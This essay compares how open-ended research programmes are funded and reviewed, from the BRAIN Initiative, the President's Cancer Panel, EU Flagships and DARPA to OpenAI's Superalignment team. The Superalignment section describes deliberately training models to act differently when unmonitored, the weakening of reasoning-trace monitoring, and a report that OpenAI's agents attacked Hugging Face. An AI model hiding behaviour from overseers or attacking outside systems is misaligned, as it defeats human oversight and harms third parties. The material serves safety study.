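Tools also need looking after. Someone has to store the data, fix the software and answer users' questions, and this work seldom wins a research grant because it isn't new. Companies may take over tools they can sell, such as microscopes, but a free database rarely makes money. The American planners saw the problem and suggested that two other NIH programmes might pay for the infrastructure. One of these, Big Data to Knowledge, was temporary and has since ended. In Europe, the Commission at first refused to fund EBRAINS after the Human Brain Project.

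The Initiative's own income has been unsteady too. Part comes from the regular budgets of the ten institutes, and part from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the law that also funded the Cancer Moonshot. The Act fixed a different sum for each year until fiscal 2026. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the NIH's budget guide and, for 2026, from SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). (SfN is the Society for Neuroscience.)

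| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The initiative's budget problems began in 2023, its best-funded year, when Cures Act money rose by $298 million and Congress responded by cutting the regular budget by $238 million. The Cures Act money fell a year later, as expected, but Congress did not restore the regular budget, and the total dropped by about 40 percent. In 2025 Congress kept most of the NIH at the previous year's level. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the scheduled reduction in money for brain research and precision medicine as the main exception.

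From 2022 to 2025 the Initiative received an average of about $506 million a year, almost exactly what the planners had asked for in 2014, before adjusting for inflation. The planners had argued that a steady ten-year commitment would draw talented people into the field, but the funding was not steady, and laboratories cannot base their hiring on a multi-year average.

The rise in 2026 was mostly another scheduled increase under the Act. It may also pay for fewer grants than it seems to, because the NIH now funds more of them several years in advance, as The Transmitter reported. Joshua Sanes, who helped write the 2014 plan, told The Transmitter that political appointees were replacing scientific leaders across the government's health agencies, and that scientific merit might no longer be the main basis for funding decisions.

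The Cures Act money has now run out. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million in regular funding for fiscal 2027, the same as in 2022. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that by early December 2026 Congress had not settled the year's budget, and the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. If the regular budget stays where it is, the Initiative will have about $234 million, roughly a third of what it had in 2023, to maintain its existing tools and build any new ones.

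## How programmes without an endpoint are reviewed

When a programme has no endpoint, its reviewers must decide what would justify stopping it. Funders have handled this in different ways. The American cancer programme has a permanent body that monitors it. The European Commission reviewed its Flagships around the time of each new grant. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, sets tests in advance and can stop paying teams that fail them.

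| | President's Cancer Panel | EU Flagship reviews | DARPA go/no-go reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Three people appointed by the president | Outside experts picked by the Commission | The programme manager, often with independent testers |
| Against what | Whatever topic the Panel chooses | The project's work plan and indicators | Numerical targets set before the work starts |
| How often | At least four meetings a year | Every year or two, and before each grant | At the end of each phase, often after one or two years |
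| What happens on failure | The Panel advises the president | The project revises its plan or changes partners | Funding can stop |

### The president's watchdog

Congress created the President's Cancer Panel in the 1971 Act to monitor the cancer programme and report any delays to the president. The panel had to meet at least twelve times a year, according to the legislative history *President's Cancer Panel*.

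The investor Benno Schmidt, first chairman of the President's Cancer Panel, had led the Panel of Consultants that proposed the programme, so he was monitoring something he had helped to design. In his first report, from 1973, he nevertheless warned President Nixon against "inordinately high expectations" and said that nobody should compare the programme to a moon shot. The Cancer Letter's *The President's Cancer Panel* reprints that part of the report.

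Schmidt also used his access to the White House to get money for NCI. The policy analyst Michael McGeary told a meeting of the President's Cancer Panel (1999) that Schmidt and his colleagues had frequently intervened at the White House when budget officials tried to restrain NCI's growth. A shortage of money can delay research, so this was part of the Panel's job. But someone who lobbies for a programme's budget is badly placed to tell the president that the programme is failing.

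The Panel complained that twelve meetings a year were too many, and in 1978 Congress reduced the minimum to four. In 1985 Congress told the Panel to evaluate the programme's efficacy every year. NCI stopped updating its operational plan in the same year, McGeary said, so the Panel lost the most obvious document for checking progress. It could have checked progress against NCI's new goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000, but it usually studied one subject at a time. In *Evaluating the National Cancer Program* (1999), the President's Cancer Panel's chairman, Harold Freeman, reviewed the Panel's meetings since 1991. Their subjects included poverty, breast cancer, leukaemia, the Human Genome Project and the "information superhighway". At one meeting in 1997 the Panel considered whether the recent fall in deaths had reached every part of the population, but Freeman listed no meeting on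 whether NCI would meet its goal.

The President's Cancer Panel decided to examine the National Cancer Program as a whole only in 1999. Freeman said that even people closely involved did not always know what the programme was meant to achieve (*Genesis and Evolution of the National Cancer Program*, 1999). The Panel knew of only one earlier evaluation, which a subcommittee of NCI's advisory board had written in 1994 at Congress's request.

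CancerNetwork's *‘Critical Disconnect’ Between Cancer Research and Cancer Care* reported the Panel's conclusion that there was a "critical disconnect" between what scientists discovered and what patients received. McGeary's figures support this. NCI's planners had expected cancer control, the work of spreading good practice, to take about 15 percent of the institute's budget by 1980. It took 8.5 percent that year and 4.2 percent in 1990. The Panel's finding was useful, but anyone could have made it in 1980 by comparing the plan with the budget.

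In its 2005–2006 report the Panel departed from its normal practice and checked what had become of its own recent recommendations, as more reviewers should. It found some progress and much left undone, according to Oncology NEWS International's *President's Cancer Panel Assesses Progress in Two Areas*. In 2024 it assessed the government's new National Cancer Plan, which it endorsed as a "roadmap" while recommending five priorities (President's Cancer Panel's *The President’s Cancer Panel Initial Assessment Of The National Cancer Plan*).

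The President's Cancer Panel has few resources for a more thorough review. Its *Charter*, renewed in May 2026, provides for half a staff-year of support and total costs of about $775,000 a year, roughly 0.01% of NCI's budget. The Panel can only give advice, and its support comes from NCI, whose programme it is supposed to monitor.

In October 2026 Michael Caputo, a Republican political operative and cancer survivor, joined the Panel. According to The Cancer Letter's *Michael Caputo appointed to President’s Cancer Panel* (2026), some people consider the Panel uniquely valuable and others think it ineffective, but both groups believe its influence depends on access to the White House. Caputo appears to have that access, and he told the newsletter that survivors need "robust research funding". He may become an effective advocate, as Schmidt was, but advocating for research is different from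 judging whether it is working.

### Reviewing the Flagships one grant at a time

The European Commission had much more power over the Flagships because it released their money in instalments. According to the Graphene Flagship (2016), the Commission reviewed both projects after their first phase and approved them to continue with additional funding.

The Human Brain Project's timetable suggests that the decision to continue was never in much doubt. In March 2016 its executive director told national funders that the crisis was over and that the project had "re-centered" its aim on building and operating computing infrastructure. (Simulating the brain was still one of its six objectives.) Ebell (2016), in *HBP Status Update for the BoF*, gave these dates:

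- 1 April: work on the next phase begins.
- June: reviewers examine the six new platforms.
- 1 July: the Commission and the project's coordinator sign the grant agreement.

The project was already revising its proposal for the next phase in response to reviewers' comments, so the reviews did affect the work. But a funder that lets the next phase begin before examining the main products of the last one has more or less decided to continue the programme.

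In 2017 reviewers also separately reviewed three subprojects, on the mouse brain, medical records and robotics, according to FLAG-ERA's *State of Play of Flagships* (2017). (FLAG-ERA is a network of national research funders that supports the Flagships.) Overall, they found good progress. In 2024 Pipa and colleagues identified the medical platform and the robotics work as among the weak spots. The extra reviews were probably a sign of concern. If so, the reviewers had noticed trouble early, but the medical and robotics work continued to the end.

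A laboratory could lose its place in the Graphene Flagship even though the programme itself was safe. FLAG-ERA reported that 27 percent of the consortium had changed and that it had shrunk by 8 percent.

The Commission also wanted a broader judgement. Science Europe, an association of research organisations, described three separate exercises in 2016: a technical review, an evaluation by independent experts, and a report on lessons learned that the Commission wrote jointly with the two projects. The independent experts, Carrozza and her colleagues, spent a year collecting data, interviewing people and comparing the Flagships with other initiatives. According to *Interim Evaluation of FET Flagships* (de Touzalin, 2017), they used five criteria, including relevance to Europe's needs and policies.

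Eunews reported that the reviewers found the Flagship scheme highly relevant but saw room for improvement. That was a reasonable answer, since the Commission had asked mostly about the scheme. But brain research is relevant to Europe's needs whether or not a particular project is making progress, so the Commission could not use a high rating for relevance to decide whether to stop funding one.

The Commission responded by promising better indicators, a two-year reporting cycle and three-year grants, according to FLAG-ERA's *FET Flagship Programme* (2018). Longer cycles save researchers a lot of paperwork but give the funder fewer chances to reconsider. No review led the Commission to stop either Flagship.

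### The Human Brain Project's fifteen indicators

The Human Brain Project used 15 key performance indicators, which are numbers that managers track against targets. It exceeded nine of the targets, according to Pipa and colleagues, who single out the ones that counted:

- institutions in Europe that used EBRAINS
- institutions worldwide that used EBRAINS
- institutions that contributed data and models to EBRAINS

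Counting users and institutions is sensible for an infrastructure, because a database that nobody uses has failed, but these measures are crude. When the Human Brain Project ended, EBRAINS had an average of fewer than six users per institution. A university counts once whether one student has opened an account or a whole department uses EBRAINS every day, so the quickest way to raise the number of institutions would be to sign up one person at each of many universities.

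The counts could provide almost no information about how well scientists understood the brain. Suppose 1,500 institutions use the atlas, each with its own theory of memory. The indicator would be just as high if all the theories were wrong. A project could therefore exceed most of its targets while its assessors wrote that the brain was "still not fully understood". A more relevant indicator would be how often models in EBRAINS correctly predicted the results of new experiments, though this would be slower to measure and scientists would argue about it.

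Frégnac thought such indicators suited industrial projects better than basic brain research, where scientists explore without knowing what they will find and often take years to publish. His complaint that the objectives and reviewers constantly changed is more serious.

Suppose a project promises to simulate 100 million neurons by its third year and manages 60 million. It then drops that target and promises 1,000 registered users by its sixth year, and gets 1,200. Reviewers in the sixth year see a project 20 percent ahead of its plan, even though nobody has lied to them.

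There were good reasons to change both the objectives and the reviewers. The mediators of 2015 had told the project to choose more achievable objectives, and new reviewers have no earlier advice to defend. A funder can get most of these benefits and still track progress by changing the reviewers but keeping some of the original measures. For example, the project would keep reporting its neuron count even after it had stopped trying to raise it, and would explain why the aim had changed.

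### DARPA and its "final exams"

DARPA dates from 1958, when the United States was alarmed by the Soviet Union's first satellite. It hires programme managers for a few years at a time and gives them unusual freedom to start programmes and end them. George Heilmeier, an engineer who had helped to develop the liquid crystal display and who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977, wrote a list of questions for anyone who wanted its money. DARPA still uses the list, known as the Heilmeier catechism:

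- What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed?
- Who cares, and what difference will success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- What are the mid-term and final "exams" to check for success?

The go/no-go reviews are based on the exams. A manager divides a programme into phases and publishes the targets for each, and a team that misses them can lose the rest of its funding. In GALE, a machine translation programme that began in 2005, competing teams had to reach a set accuracy. Human editors corrected each team's output until it meant the same as a reliable translation, and output that needed fewer changes scored better.

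This worked because people can recognise a good translation without a theory of how to produce one. Henry Markram could easily have answered Heilmeier's first question by saying that he wanted to simulate a human brain. But he would have had trouble with the last question, because nobody knew how to test whether such a simulation explained anything. The American census of brain cell types would have done better on that question, because other laboratories can check it.

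The catechism therefore keeps many open-ended goals out of DARPA, or forces people to narrow them to something they can test. The agency can be this strict because other government agencies, such as the NIH, fund more exploratory research. A country that ran all of its science this way would probably run short of ideas for DARPA to develop.

The method also relies heavily on one person, the manager who proposed the programme, who usually chooses the targets and has a large say in whether a team has met them. The manager may be tempted to relax a target that a favourite team has narrowly missed. Outside testers help prevent this, but they can't do much about a badly chosen target.

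### What an early review is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of indicator. Suppose a funder supports ten lines of research for ten years at €10 million a year each, or €1 billion in total. Three of the lines will produce something valuable by the end, but nobody knows which three.

Now the funder adds a review after the third year, which keeps 80 percent of good lines and 20 percent of bad ones. The first three years cost €300 million. On average, 2.4 good lines and 1.4 bad ones continue, and they cost €266 million over the remaining seven years, bringing the total to €566 million. The funder loses an average of 0.6 good lines.

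If the indicator is no better than a coin toss, five lines continue, the total is €650 million, and half of the good lines are stopped.

| Review after year three | Total cost (€ million) | Good lines completed | Cost per good line (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3 | 333 |
| Keeps 80% of good lines and 20% of bad ones | 566 | 2.4 | 236 |
| Coin toss | 650 | 1.5 | 433 |

The coin toss saves €350 million, but each good line costs more than it would without review, because the funder has paid for three years of work on good lines that it then drops. An indicator that is equally accurate for good and bad lines must be right about 62 percent of the time just to match the cost per good line without review.

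Even the better review is worth having only if a good line of research is worth less than about €720 million, because it saves €434 million but loses 0.6 of a good line. Most good lines are probably worth less than that, but one that might lead to a vaccine against a common cancer may not be.

The value of a milestone therefore depends on the validity of its indicator, meaning how well a result in year three predicts what the work will be worth in year ten. Funders rarely know this, and a funder that closes every line that fails its review will never find out how many good ones it has closed. It could estimate this by letting a few randomly chosen lines continue after failing and seeing how many turn out well. That would be expensive, at €70 million a line in this example, and hard to explain to a parliament.

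### Writing a milestone for an open-ended goal

Reviewers can use a milestone to test a claim that matters to whether a particular approach is working, but not to determine when people will understand the brain. The claim, test, threshold, date, judge and consequence must all be agreed in advance. The example below is a milestone for a project that simulates rat cortex in great detail, and it includes ways the project could cheat.

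| Part | Example | How a project could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detailed simulation predicts the effects of drugs better than a much simpler model | Choose a claim that nobody doubts, or one that has little to do with the goal |
| Test | Both models predict how five drugs will change the activity of real tissue | Choose drugs whose effects are already in the literature |
| Threshold | The detailed model's average error is at least 25 percent smaller | Compare it with a deliberately poor simple model |
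| Date | The end of year three | Hold the test after the next grant has begun |
| Judge | An outside laboratory does the recordings and keeps them secret until both teams have submitted predictions | Pick a laboratory that hopes to join the project |
| Consequence | Half of the simulation budget goes to an open competition | Agree only to "revise the work plan" |

Choosing which claim to test is the hardest part of a review, because a project can pass an honest test of something unimportant. In 2009 an IBM team with DARPA funding announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons. Markram called it a hoax, because the simulated neurons were far simpler than real ones. The neuron count was correct, but it did not show that the simulation worked like a cat's brain. Markram's own promise to simulate a human brain had a similar weakness, since his critics doubted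 that more detail would bring more understanding.

If the detailed model does no better than the simple one in the drug test, the project has no good reason to keep paying for the detail, at least for predicting drug effects. Passing would be less conclusive, because the model might do well on five drugs and badly on a sixth. So this kind of milestone is better at showing that an approach has failed than that it will reach the goal.

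The judge must have nothing to gain from a pass. Norton Zinder's committee found that contractors in the virus programme of the 1970s were reviewing one another, a problem that no choice of passing threshold would have fixed. Keeping the test recordings secret also helps, because a team can't tune its model to recordings it has not seen.

The consequence of failing a test can also be too harsh. If failure would close a project with 500 scientists, reviewers will look for a reason to pass it, and the scientists will have an incentive to help them find one. A funder might carry out a threat to move half of one budget, and the project could still recover if the test was wrong.

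### The case against early gates

Many scientists object that early reviews favour quick, predictable work and end slow, fundamental work. This is a strong objection, and the numbers above don't account for it because they are based on the assumption that a good line of research looks good by its third year.

Suppose instead that one of the three good lines is slow, and after three years the reviewers cannot distinguish it from a bad one. It then has a 20 percent chance of surviving, while the other two each have an 80 percent chance. The expected loss doubles from 0.6 good lines to 1.2. The total cost falls to €524 million, so the review looks even more successful in the accounts.

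The funder could wait until year six, when the slow line has had time to show results. If the review is then equally accurate for every line, the programme would cost €752 million and complete 2.4 good lines instead of 1.8. The extra 0.6 of a good line costs €228 million, which is €380 million per good line, compared with €333 million without any review. Protecting slow lines is worth this higher cost if they are the most important, as many basic scientists believe.

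A cheaper form of review is to check at year three whether a programme's tools work. A team that wants to explain memory by recording from a million neurons will not have a theory by then, but it should know whether its electrodes work. If they don't, more time may not help. A funder can also set aside some money for investigator-initiated research and judge it less often, by whether other scientists find the results worth building on. Neither method is perfect. For example, a team with working electrodes may still have the wrong idea about how memory works.

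A reasonable test could have closed the American virus programme too soon. In 1974 a reviewer might fairly have asked whether ten years of work had produced a candidate for a human cancer vaccine, and closed the programme because it had not. Two years later, research on a chicken tumour virus showed that cancer genes come from healthy cells. A better milestone would have been based on what biologists were learning from the viruses about how cancer starts. But Congress had been promised a vaccine, so few people would have thought to set that milestone.

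## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its four-year goal

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence here means an AI system much smarter than humans. None existed, but OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that one could arrive before the end of the decade. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team called Superalignment. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date", meaning the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

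OpenAI worried that its main alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, would stop working. In this method, people compare a system's answers, and developers train the system to give the kind of answers people prefer. This depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. If a system writes a million lines of complicated code, people may not notice that the code is dangerous.

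In the podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027. He said the team had wanted an ambitious but achievable goal, with a deadline soon enough to be useful if AI advanced quickly.

### An AI system to do the research

The team planned to align superintelligence by first building an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person. Many copies of this system would then work out how to align a slightly more capable successor, which would help to align the next one, and so on. Leike hoped to hand over at least 99 percent of the work to AI, which would let the same number of people support at least 100 times as much research. He had about 20 colleagues at the time and doubted that the team would ever need more than 100 people.

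The automated researcher would itself have to be aligned, and OpenAI planned three steps for this:

1. **Training.** AI systems would help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. The team would also study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.
2. **Validation.** Automated tools would search for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
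3. **Stress tests.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and find out whether its methods caught them.

As an example of a stress test, Leike said researchers could train a model to run a certain harmless command whenever its input suggested that nobody was monitoring it. If their tools missed this behaviour, they would probably miss dangerous behaviour too. He compared the test to hiring someone to check a building's security by trying to steal a fake object.

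Filan pointed out that the plan was circular. A system clever enough to solve alignment might already be dangerous, so the team would have to align it before it could help. Leike answered that the team only had to align a system of roughly human ability, and could give it small, well-defined tasks. He also thought people could check its work, because judging research is usually easier than doing it. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he compared this to football, where everyone can see whether the ball went into the goal.

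Alignment research has no defined endpoint. If an AI system proposes a faster algorithm, people can time it, but to check a proposal for making superintelligence honest, they need some way to tell whether a very clever system is being honest, which is much of the original problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the resources but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

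### What would have counted as solved

OpenAI said in a footnote that a solution had to include "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community" that the problem was solved. On Twitter, Leike defined success as the scientific community agreeing that his team had solved alignment. He told Wiblin that the team could not just convince itself, because people easily persuade themselves that they have done well at something they care about. It would have to show its data and code to outside experts and auditors.

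This was a better answer than most open-ended programmes give, because the team would not have judged its own work. But OpenAI did not say what evidence should satisfy the judges. Leike acknowledged that experts disagreed about which research was most promising and how hard the problem was, so they might well have disagreed about a solution too.

When Filan asked where the team should be along the way, Leike worked backwards from the deadline:

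| Date | What Leike wanted the team to have |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A good sense of which techniques would align the automated researcher, and confidence in them |
| Mid-2026 | An automated researcher that was mostly finished |
| Mid-2027 | A solution to the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence |

These have dates, but someone would still have had to decide how much confidence was enough. Leike also allowed for a delay if AI models were not yet capable enough to do the research. He said that if the models were good enough and the team still missed its goal, it would have to tell the public, because "we are accountable to that goal".

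Leike told Wiblin that he worried more about knowing how aligned a system was than about making it more aligned. In his example, a company has a system that could earn a billion dollars a week and is probably safe. A few experts are still worried, so the company waits a week to run more tests. The tests are inconclusive, so it waits again, and the pressure to release the system grows each week.

The team did have some measures. In an earlier randomised trial at OpenAI, people who saw criticisms written by an AI model found 50 percent more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. Another project used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to describe what activated each of about 300,000 artificial neurons in an older model. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from the description alone, and the description scored higher the more accurate the prediction was. Leike warned that this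 score only approximated human judgement and that nobody should simply maximise it. When Wiblin asked what kept him awake at night, one of Leike's answers was whether the team was measuring the right thing.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

The team published its best-known result in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023). The paper examined what happens when a supervisor is much less capable than the system it supervises. The researchers could not study people supervising superintelligence, so they used a small AI model to supervise a large one.

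The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on a task using correct answers. This was the weak supervisor, and they had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained a large model on those labels. This was the student.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. This was the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student covered:

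performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 percent of questions right and the ceiling is 90 percent. A student that gets 75 percent right has recovered half of the gap. A student that copies its supervisor gets 60 percent right and recovers none of it.

Burns and his colleagues might have expected copying, because they were training the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. But a large model has already learned a great deal from reading text. The labels may only need to show it which task people want done, after which it can use what it knows. The students did in fact beat their supervisors almost everywhere, though by very different amounts:

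| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Clear gains from going through models of intermediate size |
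| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Roughly 10 to 20 points more, after extra training on the conversations |

A small change to the training produced the improvement on language questions. Normally the student is penalized whenever it disagrees with the supervisor's label. The researchers added a term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer differed from the label. With this method, GPT-4 came close to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, under a supervisor only as good as the much older GPT-2. The researchers had set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, which makes it less likely that they tuned the methods to the test.

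The students did worst at predicting people's preferences, the task that mattered most for alignment. They recovered very little on this task, which is a central step in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that the existing method would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. None of their improvements worked on every task.

They also gave two reasons the experiment might be too easy. The large models' training text probably included people's answers to similar questions, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers that could be used to train a future model. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. A side experiment eased the first worry a little by showing that an old image classifier could successfully supervise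 a stronger vision model pretrained without labels.

The performance gap recovered is useful for comparing methods, but the team could not have used it to determine when its work was finished. Calculating it requires correct answers, which nobody has for truly superhuman tasks. It also measures average accuracy. In the example above, a student that recovers 80 percent of the gap gets 84 percent of questions right, which is impressive given its poor teacher but would be alarming in a system meant to detect dangerous code. The experiments did not test whether a model would deliberately hide what it knew.

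Burns and colleagues asked in the paper what would convince them that they had a solution, and wrote, "we do not claim to have a complete answer". They expected to need experiments closer to the real problem, better methods and a scientific understanding of why the methods worked. This meant that five months into a four-year programme, the team had not settled what it was trying to produce.

That same month OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, offered $10 million to researchers outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a $150,000 fellowship. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. The money funded investigator-initiated research on open questions that OpenAI had listed, such as weak-to-strong generalisation.

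Other researchers have since worked out more of the theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on how far a student can go wrong, and traces the student's main limitations to the quality of the supervisor and the training objective. It also finds that too much training on weak labels makes the student pick up the supervisor's errors, as Burns and colleagues had seen in practice. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes how a student can overtake its teacher by correcting the teacher's wrong labels or by extending what it has learned to kinds of example that the labels did not cover.

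The type of error matters a great deal. If a supervisor mislabels one film review in five at random, a student can still learn what a positive review looks like. But if the supervisor labels every sarcastic review as positive, the student can easily learn that rule too. Human supervisors probably make many systematic mistakes like this, so the theory gives some reason for hope but no guarantee.

### The missing computing power

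*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given it anything close to the promised 20 percent. The team got its computing time through the ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

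It is surprisingly hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was so vague. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the final year. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year:

| Reading of the promise | Units in each of the four years | Total | Due by mid-May 2024 |
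|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | About 17 |
| 5% a year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | About 4 |
| 1% a year, then the rest | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 | Less than 1 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still have been on schedule. Leike had also told Wiblin that the computing power was for solving the problem and not necessarily for his team, so OpenAI could have counted other teams' work towards the promise. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its capacity had grown fivefold by the fourth year, the promised 20 percent would have been 4 percent of the new total.

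Leike seems to have relied on goodwill to settle these details. In the summer of 2023 he was "pretty confident" that the team could get more than 20 percent if it had a good plan. The European Commission, by contrast, had set out its contribution to the Human Brain Project in a schedule of grants, so outsiders could later compare the plan with what the Commission paid. OpenAI published no schedule for Superalignment, and its executives interpreted the promise and decided whether to approve the team's requests.

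### The end of the team

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for this, but most of the staff rebelled, and Altman soon returned. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing. He left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting computing power got worse after this, while another said the trouble had been there from the start. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share.

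Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. In a friendly statement quoted by Fortune (2024), he said he was confident that OpenAI would build advanced AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike was much more critical when he explained his own resignation on 17 May. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

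OpenAI then told the 25 or so people left on the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team after ten months and moving them to other jobs. A second report in Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, said the company would fold the team into its broader research.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They wanted rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn interpreted this as a shift from research on making much more powerful models safe to testing the models OpenAI was currently developing.

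Researchers have good reason to work on current models, because they can find out quickly whether a method works. Leike had wanted to try his team's methods on GPT-5. But OpenAI had set up Superalignment to prepare for problems its models did not yet have, and tests of current models may not reveal those problems.

### A new timetable for automated researchers

OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher and set new dates for it. In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, said that the company planned to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026. The Decoder reported that the company wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects by March 2028. A columnist at The Information was struck by how specific this was. The dates were specific, but part of the goal for 2028 was to define what an automated researcher is. Altman said the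 goal was to have "a true automated AI researcher and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said it was making strong progress towards the 2028 goal.

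OpenAI reported that by mid-August its AI agents were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every day its researchers worked. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledged that such numbers are easier to collect than to interpret. They are proxy indicators, and OpenAI was judging its own success, which Leike had said would not be enough for alignment.

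The goal had also changed. In 2023 Leike divided his team's work into ordinary engineering, such as writing code and running experiments, and deciding what alignment research to do when the problem was still "so vague and confusing". He expected AI companies to automate the engineering anyway, and wanted his team to concentrate on automating the decisions about research. OpenAI's 2026 figures mostly cover engineering, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its agents produced. The company now hopes that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", an idea that other studies began to test in 2026. Its timetable has no separate date for this.

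OpenAI also did not claim to have solved alignment, and wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI systems that improve themselves while remaining aligned. In an essay published the same day, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily. He also warned that reading a model's written reasoning, one of the main ways to check what it is doing, was becoming less reliable.

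OpenAI can find computing power for safety when it faces an immediate problem. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Most of the computing power it then used for such training on its newest class of model went to testing safety and security improvements. Superalignment, by contrast, had been asking for resources to deal with problems that might arise years later.

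OpenAI has also closed its mission alignment team, a separate group that is easily confused with Superalignment. Altman announced the team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its head. Its job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, not to research how to control superintelligence. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had moved the group's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The closure may reflect OpenAI's internal priorities, but it provides very little evidence about progress on alignment.

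### No test, or no support?

Lack of support better explains why the team ended. It closed 14 months before the first of Leike's interim dates, so it could not yet have missed any of them. Leike's public account agrees with what the anonymous sources told Kahn. They may all have seen the dispute from the team's side, but OpenAI has offered no figures to contradict them. If the source who said the trouble began at the start is right, OpenAI never fully supported the team.

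A vague goal does not by itself end a programme. The Human Brain Project's goal was at least as vague, yet the project ran for its full ten years despite a revolt and several changes of leadership. The European Commission had committed itself through formal agreements and could not have dropped the project quickly.

The missing test may still have made the team easier to neglect. A product team asking for more chips can cite customers or revenue. Superalignment could cite a method that recovered 10 percent of a gap on one task and 80 percent on another, but would then have had to explain why either number mattered. If Kahn's sources are right that the team depended on Sutskever's influence, its results alone were not enough to get its requests approved. But nobody has published OpenAI's reasons for refusing them, so this is a guess.

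Pachocki's statement that no laboratory had solved the problem by September 2026 suggests that the team would probably have missed its deadline even with all the computing power it wanted, since other companies had kept their own alignment teams going throughout. This is weak evidence, because none of those companies is known to have spent a fifth of its computing power on the problem. If Leike's team had announced a solution in 2027, experts would have had to argue about whether it was one, because there was no agreed test.

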